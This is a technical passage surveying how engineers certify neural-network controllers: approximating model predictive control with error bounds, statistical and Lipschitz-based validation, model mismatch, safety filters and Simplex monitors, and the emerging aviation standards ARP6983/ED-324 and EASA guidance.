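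The bound W_max is another assumption. Universal approximation ensures that good weights exist, but nobody knows what they are for a real machine, especially in a deep network, so the designer has to guess W_max. If the guess is too small, a projection can stop the weights from reaching useful values, and the theorem no longer applies. A larger guess is safer but loosens the bound on the tracking error.

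The limit ε̄ also holds only inside a bounded region, so the proof has to show that the machine never leaves it. Even with ε = 0, the derivation only ensures that |e| stays below √(2V(0)), and V(0) includes the initial weight error. If the weights start at a distance of 5 from their ideal values, γ is 10 and the initial tracking error is 0.2, the tracking error could grow to 1.6 before it shrinks. Raising γ to 100 lowers this bound to 0.54, but the faster updates react more strongly to measurement noise and delays, which the equations leave out. Sanner and Slotine used a switching controller that takes over at the edge of the region, which requires a known bound on f outside it.

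## Replacing a predictive controller by a network with a known error margin

Model predictive control (MPC) has a proof of stability, but the proof does not automatically apply to a faster neural network that copies the controller. If an engineer can limit the difference between the two controllers, the proof also covers the network, without a separate Lyapunov function for the network itself.

### The transfer argument

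Let κ(x) be the MPC's command at state x, and κ(x) + e(x) the network's. Under the network, the plant moves as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), κ(x(k)) + e(x(k))).

It would move in the same way under the MPC if something disturbed each command by e(x). An MPC that tolerates every disturbance up to a size η therefore tolerates the network's error too, provided that the error stays within η at every state the loop visits. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, built a design procedure on this:

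1. Choose η and design an MPC that stays feasible and stable under any command error up to η.
2. Solve the MPC at many states and train a network on the results.
3. Show that the network's error is at most η.
4. Run the network in place of the MPC, with the MPC's guarantees.

The robust MPC leaves room for the network's error by planning with narrower limits. Suppose that a change in the command changes the next state by at most L_u times as much, and that a change in the present state changes the next one by at most L_x times as much. After n steps with errors up to η, the state can be off its predicted value by at most

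L_uη(1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(n−1)),

so the plan keeps the nth predicted state at least this far from its limits.

These margins also ensure that a plan exists at the next step. The new state differs from its prediction by at most L_uη. If the controller reuses the rest of the old plan, that difference grows to at most L_x^i L_uη after i more steps. The margin for step i + 1 exceeds the margin for step i by exactly this bound, so the rest of the old plan still satisfies the constraints with the required margins. A simple control law supplies the missing last step and must bring the slightly displaced state back into the final set.

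As with linear plants, the MPC's cost then falls at every step except close to the equilibrium, so the state converges to a small set around it. The controller can bring the state to the equilibrium itself by switching to a linear law once the state is in the final set.

When L_x is above 1, the margins grow quickly. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x + u with |x| ≤ 1 and η = 0.05, they are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18 for the first three steps. At the ninth step the margin is 1.04, which exceeds the limit of 1 and leaves no permitted states. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier method with margins of this type would have allowed a command error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on their test plant. They assume instead that some feedback law makes neighbouring trajectories converge, so the margins level off. At the end of their 180-step horizon, the state limits are about 27% tighter than the real ones.

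### Why the error bound is the hard step

Training does not ensure that the error stays within η, and checking it afterwards is difficult because κ has no formula. Computing κ at a single state means solving an optimisation problem, and the bound has to hold at infinitely many states. For linear plants, a mixed-integer program can compute the largest error exactly, but a nonlinear plant's MPC law lacks the piecewise affine form this method requires.

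Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to control two connected water tanks, using 6,372 plans from an MPC without extra margins. Even at the states it was trained on, only 38.56% of the network's plans satisfied all the MPC's constraints.

### Validation by sampling

Hertneck and colleagues test whole trajectories. They draw a random starting state, let the network control the simulated plant until the state reaches the final set, and solve the MPC problem at every state visited for comparison. The run passes if the error never exceeds η. Because the starting states are drawn independently, the runs are independent and standard statistics apply to them, even though errors within a run are related.

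Let μ be the true probability that a run passes, and m the share of N test runs that pass. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that m is too optimistic by ε or more. To derive it, take any s > 0. Markov's inequality gives

P(m − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · (E e^(s(X−μ)))^N,

where X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and E denotes the average over random starting states. For any X between 0 and 1, that average is at most e^(s²/8). The right-hand side is then at most e^(−sNε + Ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε:

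P(m − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²).

Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, N is 4.605/0.0002, or about 23,000 runs. If all of them pass, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs stay within the error limit. N does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network.

The confidence level means that a controller with a true pass rate below 99% would have at most a 1% chance of passing the test. The pass rate is the probability that a run will pass from a new starting state drawn from the same distribution as the test states. Neither percentage guarantees success from a particular starting state. If all the failures come from one corner of the region and an operator always starts the plant there, every run may fail. A failed run may still be stable, since failure shows only that the error exceeded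 η somewhere.

Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two states, where the controller had to hold an unstable operating point by adjusting the coolant flow. The permitted error was 0.0051, about 0.25% of the command's range. They trained a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 units on 1.6 million MPC solutions, and it passed 99.87% of 34,980 test runs. Using a two-sided version of the inequality, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), they concluded that the true pass rate was at least 99%. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

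They increase the number of runs until the check passes. This slightly weakens the stated confidence, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, repeat a successful check on a fresh sample.

### Fewer runs for the same statement

Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary here because it must also hold for pass rates near 50%, where test results vary most. Yu and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the small variation when nearly every run passes. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2021) uses the binomial distribution directly, as the earlier 3/n rule does. The table shows how many runs each method needs, if all of them succeed, to establish a pass rate of at least 99% with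 99% confidence.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 26,492 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 23,026 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1,238 |
| Binomial | 459 |

With the binomial calculation, the reactor's 34,980 runs would have put the failure rate below about 0.2% instead of 1%.

Karg and colleagues also allow for some failures and for several candidate controllers. If a controller may fail f of the runs and there are M candidates, it is enough to take

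N ≥ (f + ln(M/δ) + √(2f ln(M/δ))) / ε,

where ε is the failure probability to rule out. Their plant is a simulated kite that tows a boat and must stay above 100 metres, although it pulls hardest close to that height. The expert is an MPC that plans for four combinations of wind speed and glide ratio. They trained four networks, each with six hidden layers of 30 units, on versions of the MPC that aimed to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres above the limit. For ε = 0.02, δ = 10⁻⁶ and three permitted failures, the formula gives 1,388 flights.

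| Safety margin | Flights below 100 m, out of 1,388 | Average pull | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 227.5 kN | No |
| 2 m | 8 | 226.0 kN | No |
| 4 m | 3 | 224.2 kN | Yes |
| 6 m | 1 | 222.2 kN | Yes |

The four-metre margin reduces the pull by about 1.5%. Karg and colleagues check the height directly, with gusts and errors in the state estimate included, and their guarantee covers flights of 60 seconds. Unlike the reactor's guarantee, it does not include an error bound for the network or a proof of stability, and it depends on the assumed distributions of wind and starting states. When they replaced these distributions with three alternatives, two of which included values outside the assumed ranges, the four-metre controller still failed in at most three of 1,388 flights each time.

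### A bound that covers every state

A deterministic certificate must also bound the error at states between the training points. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) does so by limiting how steep the MPC law and the network can be. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen extend this to MPC laws whose steepness is bounded only locally.

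Take any state x, and let d be its distance from a nearby training point. Between the two, the MPC's command changes by at most L_MPC d and the network's by at most L_NN d, where each L is a Lipschitz constant. At the training point itself, the two commands differ by at most some τ. The error at x is therefore at most (L_MPC + L_NN)d + τ, which stays within η if

d ≤ r = (η − τ) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

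The certificate follows if every state has a suitable training point within r. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose η and a smaller τ, and design a robust MPC for η.
2. Estimate L_MPC, choose L_NN and calculate r.
3. Estimate the set of states from which the MPC has a solution, and cover it with points so that no state is farther than r from one.
4. Solve the MPC at every point and train the network on the results. For the reactor, the program shrinks the weight matrices after any training step that would make the network steeper than L_NN.
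5. Check that the largest error over all training points is at most τ and that the network respects L_NN. If not, adjust the settings and train again.

Alsmeier and colleagues tried this in simulation on a chemical reactor and on the vertical motion of a drone.

| | Reactor | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| States | 4 | 2 |
| Permitted error η | 0.05 (10% of command range) | 3 N (5% of command range) |
| L_MPC, L_NN | 3.15, 3.5 | 20, 25 |
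| Covering distance r | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Training points | 6.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 32 units | 3 of 16 units |
| Largest error in 100 simulated runs | 0.00086 | 1.35 N |

No run broke a limit. Solving the reactor's MPC problem at all the training points takes about 37 hours on one processor thread, at an average of 20.7 milliseconds per point.

The number of points grows exponentially with the number of states. A box as wide as the reactor's but with twelve states would need more than 10²⁴ points at the same r. Certifying an error limit of 0.005 instead of 0.05 would also take roughly 15,000 times as many points, even though the reactor network's largest observed error was 58 times smaller than permitted. A large η is therefore more practical, but it makes the MPC more cautious than the network's actual error requires.

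### What the deterministic certificate assumes

The theorem requires smooth equations for the plant, the cost and the limits. The MPC's optimal plan must also change smoothly with the state. Three conditions from optimisation theory ensure this: the limits that the plan reaches must be independent of one another, each must restrict the plan, and the cost must curve upwards in the directions that remain free. These conditions may fail on a set of states with zero volume. The theorem also assumes a continuously distributed random disturbance, so the plant has zero probability of landing on one of those states and the guarantee holds "almost surely".

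The proof is deterministic, but for these two plants its inputs come from sampling and are less well supported than the theorem. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the reactor's L_MPC from slopes at 10,000 points, and the control law could be steeper between them. With the training error achieved, the certificate would still hold for an L_MPC of up to 4.6, about 45% above the estimate. The set of feasible states also comes from a grid.

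The nearby training point must also lie in the same smooth part of the MPC law. If the law jumps, as when a vehicle can pass a pillar on either side, the nearest training point may be on the wrong side of the jump. Alsmeier and colleagues do not check this condition, but their training results offer some reassurance. The reactor's grid points are about 0.006 apart, and the network matches the MPC at all of them to within 0.0014. Since the network's slope is at most 3.5, the MPC's commands at neighbouring points differ by at most about 0.024, so any larger jump would have to be reversed between grid points.

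### What the margin costs

A larger permitted error makes the network easier to train and certify, but the MPC must then plan within tighter limits. The next table compares the percentage by which each design has narrowed the state limits at the last constrained step of its plan. Some of these percentages are calculated from the published formulas and constants.

| Plant | Permitted error, share of command range | Steps in plan | Narrowing of state limits | Network |
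|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state reactor, Hertneck and colleagues | 0.26% | 180 | 27% | 2, 50 and 50 units |
| Two-state benchmark, Yu and colleagues | 0.0065% | 5 | 0.02% | 8 hidden layers |
| Drone, Alsmeier and colleagues | 5% | 30 | 31% (height), 37% (speed) | 3 layers of 16 units |
| Four-state reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues | 10% | 10 | 25% | 3 layers of 32 units |

When Yu and colleagues tightened the limits, their MPC became infeasible at only 95 more states on a grid of about 160,000. But for a plant with two state variables, they needed six million samples and a network with more than a million weights. The drone's network has fewer than a thousand weights, but its MPC can't use about a third of the permitted range at the end of its plan. Alsmeier and colleagues compare each network only with the robust MPC it copies, so their tests do not show how much the tighter limits reduce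 performance.

Wang and colleagues avoid the margin by repairing the network's plan while the controller runs. Their program linearises the plant around the plan, finds the closest plan that satisfies the linearised constraints, and repeats this up to ten times. This raised the share of feasible plans for the water tanks from 38.56% to 99.92%. They also prove that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium if every plan is feasible and its objective value is close enough to the optimum. However, they bound the gap from the optimum partly by random sampling, and they note that the resulting probability does not by itself establish stability.

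### Speed, and the case for a faster solver

The measured gains range from 35-fold to more than 3,000-fold.

| Plant | MPC, average | Network, average | Ratio | Time between commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state reactor, Hertneck and colleagues | 710 ms | 3 ms | 237 | 100 ms |
| Four-state reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues | 20.7 ms | 0.59 ms | 35 | 30,000 ms |
| Drone, Alsmeier and colleagues | 41.8 ms | 0.52 ms | 80 | 50 ms |
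| Water tanks, Wang and colleagues | 140 ms | 0.043 ms | 3,300 | 1,400 ms |
| Water tanks with repaired plans | 140 ms | 1.33 ms | 105 | 1,400 ms |

Network copies have also controlled real machines. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) describes the first use of a robust MPC and its network copy on a real robot arm, but leaves advance statistical guarantees for such experiments to future work. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reports tests of a certified copy of a steering MPC on a physical vehicle.

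Better solvers may make the neural-network copy unnecessary. The studies in the table timed general-purpose optimisation software on ordinary computers, and a solver written for a specific MPC could be much faster. Karg and colleagues acknowledge that code-generation tools already run nonlinear MPC on low-cost microcontrollers. A large network also takes time to evaluate, and Li and You warn that this delay may cancel the advantage. For the four-state reactor, the slowest MPC solution took 86 milliseconds of the available 30 seconds, so the copy isn't needed for speed there.

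Karg and colleagues argue that accounting for uncertainty makes the optimisation much larger. Planning for four outcomes at each of the kite's 40 steps would produce about 10²⁴ branches, so their predictive controller branches only once. Yu and colleagues note that even efficient solvers can take too long as problems become more complex. The drone's predictive controller took 42 milliseconds on average and 214 at worst, and the worst case was over four times the interval between commands. The kite's network took 32 milliseconds on average and 33 at most, running on an 89-megahertz microcontroller.

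The case for replacing a model predictive controller (MPC) with a neural network is convincing for fast plants, small processors and MPCs that plan for many possible outcomes. Where a solver reliably finishes in time, the engineer can keep the original MPC and needs no margin for a network's error. An online solver can also use a new objective, limit or plant parameter immediately, whereas a network would need new training data, often millions of MPC solutions, and another validation.

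## From a proof about a model to a machine in service

The proofs described so far usually assume that the plant moves exactly as the model predicts, that the controller knows the true state, that commands take effect on time, and that the computer makes no rounding errors. Real machines violate all four to some degree, so an engineer needs to know how large each departure can become before the proof no longer applies.

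### Where the machine departs from the model

Suppose the inverted pendulum's motor delivers less torque than the model assumes. Near the upright position, the earlier V still decreases if the shortfall is below about 26%. Between 26% and 50%, the pendulum remains stable, but this V no longer proves it. Beyond 50%, the upright position is unstable. A proof can allow for a wrong constant in this way, but it is harder to allow for behaviour the model leaves out, such as the InnoCube satellite's reaction wheels failing to respond just after switching on.

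Measurement errors move where the machine comes to rest. If the pendulum's angle sensor reads one degree too high, the linear law holds the pendulum two degrees to the other side. The consequences can be much worse in an aircraft. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air as about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software reacted as designed and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

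A continuous-time proof also assumes that the torque responds to the state immediately. Under the linear law, the pendulum becomes unstable near the upright once its measurements are 0.4 seconds old. Faster machines tolerate less delay, as the quadcopter networks of Izzo and colleagues showed. Timing can matter even when the loop stays stable. For example, the safety verdict for the competition pendulum depended on how often the torque changed.

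Rounding can affect both the verifier and the controller. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, but 1 when it adds the 1 last. A verifier that ignores rounding errors can declare a false property proved. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that no such images existed within the permitted range. A verifier can avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

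On the controller's own processor, 32-bit rounding changes the pendulum's torque by roughly a ten-millionth, which hardly matters. Some small processors use 8-bit numbers. If the torque can change only in steps of 1/127, or about 0.008, the linear law's torque rounds to zero whenever the pendulum is at rest and leaning less than 0.008 radians, so gravity tips it further. The pendulum settles about half a degree to one side, while the torque switches rapidly between zero and the first step.

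### Proving stability from measurements

When nobody knows the plant's equations well enough, an engineer can measure how the plant responds and prove stability for every plant that fits the measurements. Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, do this for a known network and an unknown linear plant.

Suppose a and b are unknown in the plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k). If the state goes from 1 to 1.2 without a command, and from 1 to 0.5 with the command −0.7, then a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the law u = −0.7x halves the state at every step. If each reading of the next state could be wrong by up to 0.05, a lies between 1.15 and 1.25 and b between 0.86 and 1.14. The law still stabilises every plant that fits the data, because it multiplies the state by a − 0.7b at each step, and the second measurement puts that factor between 0.45 and 0.55.

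For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues combine the data with quadratic constraints on its units, as in the earlier proofs for known plants. Without noise, their condition is equivalent to the one for a known plant, with recorded states and commands in place of the plant's matrices. With noise, the condition must hold for every plant that could have produced the data with total noise within a given limit. The size of the computation depends mainly on the number of units in the network.

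A plant with n states and m inputs needs only n + m measured steps, but the states and commands must vary independently. Recordings of normal operation may not meet this condition. Under the law u = −0.7x, for example, every command is the same multiple of the state, so no amount of data can separate their effects. A network that is nearly linear over the states the plant visits causes almost the same problem. A separate experiment that uses chosen commands instead of the network's can supply suitable data.

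Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a network of two hidden layers of 32 tanh units. Three steps of 0.02 seconds were enough to certify a region of attraction with an area of 1.76, or 1.42 with noise. The noise was limited to a total error in the angle of only about 0.0007 radians (0.04 degrees) over the three steps. The method also requires a linear plant, which is a larger restriction. The test used the linearised pendulum, so the certified region does not automatically hold for a real one, in which gravity's effect depends on the sine of the angle.

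### When the form of the equations is known

The method in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* covers nonlinear plants, but the engineer must know which functions appear in the equations. The plant has the form

x′ = AZ(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and only the matrix of coefficients A is unknown. For a pendulum with friction, the list needs the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. Extra functions do no harm in principle, since their coefficients can be zero.

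The engineer records states, commands and the rates at which the states change. The engineer needs at least as many samples as functions, and the samples must vary enough to tell the functions apart. Without noise, these data determine A exactly. The program then trains the controller and V together using counterexamples. It checks V with the solver dReal everywhere except in a small ball around the equilibrium, where it uses the linearised loop.

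If the recorded rates contain errors, collected in a matrix D, the estimate of A is wrong too. The resulting error in V′ is the product of ∇V, D and a vector w that the program can calculate from the data. D itself is unknown, but for any positive number α

−2∇V · Dw ≤ α|Dᵀ∇V|² + |w|²/α,

and a known limit on D bounds the first term on the right. Training requires V to fall even after this worst case has been added, and adjusts α along with the weights.

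The three tests were all simulations. The Lorenz system in the table is a standard model of chaotic motion.

| Plant | States | Samples | Error in recorded rates | Radius of ball | Largest radius the local proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 300 | none | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Magnetically levitated ball | 3 | 50 | none | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 50 | up to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

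The proof inside the ball is weaker than the proof outside it because it relies on sampling. It requires an upper limit on how sharply the closed-loop equations curve, and the program uses the largest value it finds at densely sampled states. The true maximum could lie between the samples and be higher. To invalidate the proof, it would have to be more than eight times the sampled value for the Lorenz system, but only about 1.55 times for the levitated ball.

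Rates of change are also hard to measure accurately. If an engineer calculates a velocity from two angle readings taken 0.02 seconds apart, and each is wrong by up to 0.001 radians, the velocity can be wrong by 0.1, ten times the error allowed in the pendulum test. Taking more samples does not solve the problem, because the limit on D grows with the number of samples and allows all the errors to point in the same direction. The method could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 samples. However, the proof covers only errors in the recorded data, not gusts during later operation or a friction term missing from the list of functions.

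### Staying close to a trusted model

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) start with a finished network and a reference loop that engineers already trust, which consists of a linear model and a conventional controller. They calculate how far the real loop can deviate from the reference.

Let x be the real state, x̂ the reference state and ζ = x − x̂ their difference. Both loops start from the same state, so ζ begins at zero. It then changes according to

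ζ′ = Aζ + B(π(x) − π*(x̂)) + B̃δ,

where π is the network, π* is the reference controller and δ contains the plant's nonlinear or uncertain part. The difference between the two commands has two components:

π(x) − π*(x̂) = [π(x) − π(x̂)] + [π(x̂) − π*(x̂)].

By the mean value theorem, the first bracket equals ζ times a slope of the network somewhere between x and x̂. The second is the network's training error along the reference path. The program bounds these quantities and δ with quadratic constraints, then uses a Lyapunov-like function of ζ to find a number γ such that

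‖y − ŷ‖ < γ√(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²).

Here y and ŷ are the outputs of the two loops, d is the signal they should follow, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a whole signal over time.

For a simulated robot arm with one joint and a network of 13 hidden units, the program found γ = 0.040, a bound of 4%. This bound and the network's published slopes cannot both be right. With those slopes, the network's torque near rest would fall by 7 for each radian added to the target angle, whereas the reference controller's rises by 9. The network would also push the arm away from rest more strongly than gravity pulls it back, making the arm unstable.

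The second test used a simulated Mars lander and a network with three hidden layers of 40 units. The bounds ranged from 9.9% to 19.9% for the three position coordinates and from 1.2% to 2.4% for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the final error was at most 170 metres along one axis, where the lander started more than 8 kilometres away, and at most 460 metres along the other, where it started about 4 kilometres away.

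Zenati and Aouf's γ limits only the total deviation over time, yet they draw the bound for the arm as a band around the reference path that the output never leaves. If the limit on ‖y − ŷ‖ is 0.04, a deviation of 1 lasting 0.0016 seconds satisfies the limit, since √0.0016 = 0.04. Their second theorem does limit the largest deviation at any moment, but the results they report for both machines use γ. They also show a failed landing whose path stays inside the predicted band, so staying close to a reference doesn't guarantee success.

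The method also requires a network with a smooth response, which excludes ReLU units. Its continuous-time analysis does not account for sampling, rounding or computing delays. Zenati and Aouf acknowledge both limits and leave them to future work.

### Filtering the network's commands

All of these methods rely on assumptions fixed before the machine starts. A safety filter instead checks each command while the machine runs and changes it as little as possible. Suppose that a barrier function B is zero or negative at every safe state. Given the network's command u_net, the filter solves the problem

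minimise |u − u_net|²
subject to ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ −αB(x), with u within the motor's limits,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. B may rise while the state is well inside the safe set, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The condition ensures that B(x(t))e^(αt) never increases, so B cannot become positive. If the command enters the equations linearly, as the pendulum's torque does, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

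For the pendulum, let B = V − 3.5 and α = 1. At a lean of 1 radian and a velocity of 1 radian per second away from the upright, V is 2.125, so the filter lets V rise at a rate of at most 1.375. The equations of motion give

V′ = 5.10 + 10T,

so the torque must be −0.373 or lower. If the network asks for −0.5, the filter passes it through. If the network asks for −0.2, the filter sends −0.373 to the motor.

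With a motor limited to torques between −0.3 and 0.3, no command meets the condition at this state. The filter could apply the strongest correction available, but that would not guarantee safety. To avoid this, the designer has to find a smaller safe set in which every state has an admissible command, and prove that property for the motor's real limits. For a machine with many state variables, this can be as hard as verifying the network.

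The filter also needs a model to calculate V′. If the motor is 20% weaker than the model assumes, the corrected torque has the effect of −0.298 and V rises at 2.12 instead of 1.375. At the edge of the safe set, where the filter should stop V from rising, the same error could let the pendulum leave the set. The designer can require a larger decrease in V to allow for model errors, but this leaves fewer admissible commands.

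### Switching to a trusted controller

A monitor can also switch to a trusted controller instead of correcting commands, as in the Simplex architecture. For the pendulum, the linear law could take over when V becomes too large. The monitor must act early because it samples the state only at intervals. With torques of up to 1, V can rise by as much as 27 per second within the ellipse V ≤ 3.5, or 1.35 between samples taken 0.05 seconds apart. The linear law must therefore take over once V reaches 2.15, so the network controls the pendulum in about three-fifths of the ellipse's area.

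The US Air Force has used such a monitor on F-16 fighters since 2014 to keep pilots from flying into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes control only when waiting would bring the aircraft too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona and the aircraft entered a dive of about 55 degrees. The system began the recovery just below 9,000 feet, at about 650 knots, and the pilot survived.

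The same design can protect against a network's mistakes, because the monitor checks the aircraft's predicted path regardless of who or what is flying. The design still depends on an accurate map, a correct position and a good model of the recovery manoeuvre. That manoeuvre must also work from every state in which it may be needed.

### The joint aviation standard

Aviation has the most developed rules for approving software that controls a machine. A manufacturer first analyses what would happen if each function failed, then assigns the function a level from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure has no effect on safety). Higher levels require more evidence. For conventional software, developers trace each requirement through the design to the source code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that this does not work for a trained network, because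 its weights do not correspond to individual requirements.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Their standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. When EUROCAE opened a European review in August 2025, the committee planned to publish in June 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target and lists another committee meeting for 7 December.

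The 2025 draft covers only networks trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known correct answers, and only functions up to level C, where a failure would be serious but not hazardous or catastrophic. It also requires training to end before the network enters service. The committee may still change these limits before publication.

Few of the controllers in the earlier sections would qualify under the first issue of the standard. The drone, tokamak and satellite networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which SAE International and EUROCAE leave to a second issue. EUROCAE expects to publish, by 30 June 2027, a study of what that issue would need. Adaptive controllers fall outside the first issue because their weights change during operation. A network that copies a predictive controller fits best, since it learns from examples and then stays fixed, but it would qualify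 only if its failure would be no worse than level C.

Under the draft, developers would set requirements for performance and data quality, follow a controlled development process and show that they have met its objectives. SAE International and EUROCAE call this a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on the network meeting specified thresholds for performance and error. Their summary does not list a formal proof as a requirement, but a proof could still be strong evidence that a network meets a threshold. For a network that copies a predictive controller, for example, a natural threshold would be the largest command error that the original controller tolerates.

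### The European regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance and legal rules in parallel. Its guidance divides AI into three levels according to the role of people. These levels are separate from the A-to-E levels for failures. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 people and AI work together, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. The second issue of the guidance, dated 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA has since released for comment a proposed third issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

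The legal rules are at an earlier stage. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that the consultation lasted three months.

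EASA's first proposal sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA was still moving towards these more specific requirements in September 2026.

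EASA's guidance sets objectives but leaves much of the method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance gives limited help with turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into evidence about a network. One difficulty is defining the range of conditions in which the network has to work. A stability proof can supply part of that definition, because it identifies the angles and speeds from which the controller is certain to recover. But the proof does not cover conditions such as icing or a failed sensor unless the model includes them.

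*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) also cites criticism that developers can verify some of the objectives only by testing and others not at all. Testing is more practical for level C functions, whose failure would be major rather than catastrophic. The usual limit for major failures is one per 100,000 flight hours, which would take about 300,000 hours without a failure to demonstrate at 95% confidence, compared with three billion for catastrophic failures.

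A developer can also reduce what must be proved about the network by putting a conventional monitor around it. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, describes this approach for uncrewed aircraft. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), co-written by Ignacio Vidal Franco of Boeing, recommends monitoring during operation and argues that good performance is not enough without a predictable fallback. The monitor and fallback can then go through the established process for conventional software, at whatever level the hazard requires.
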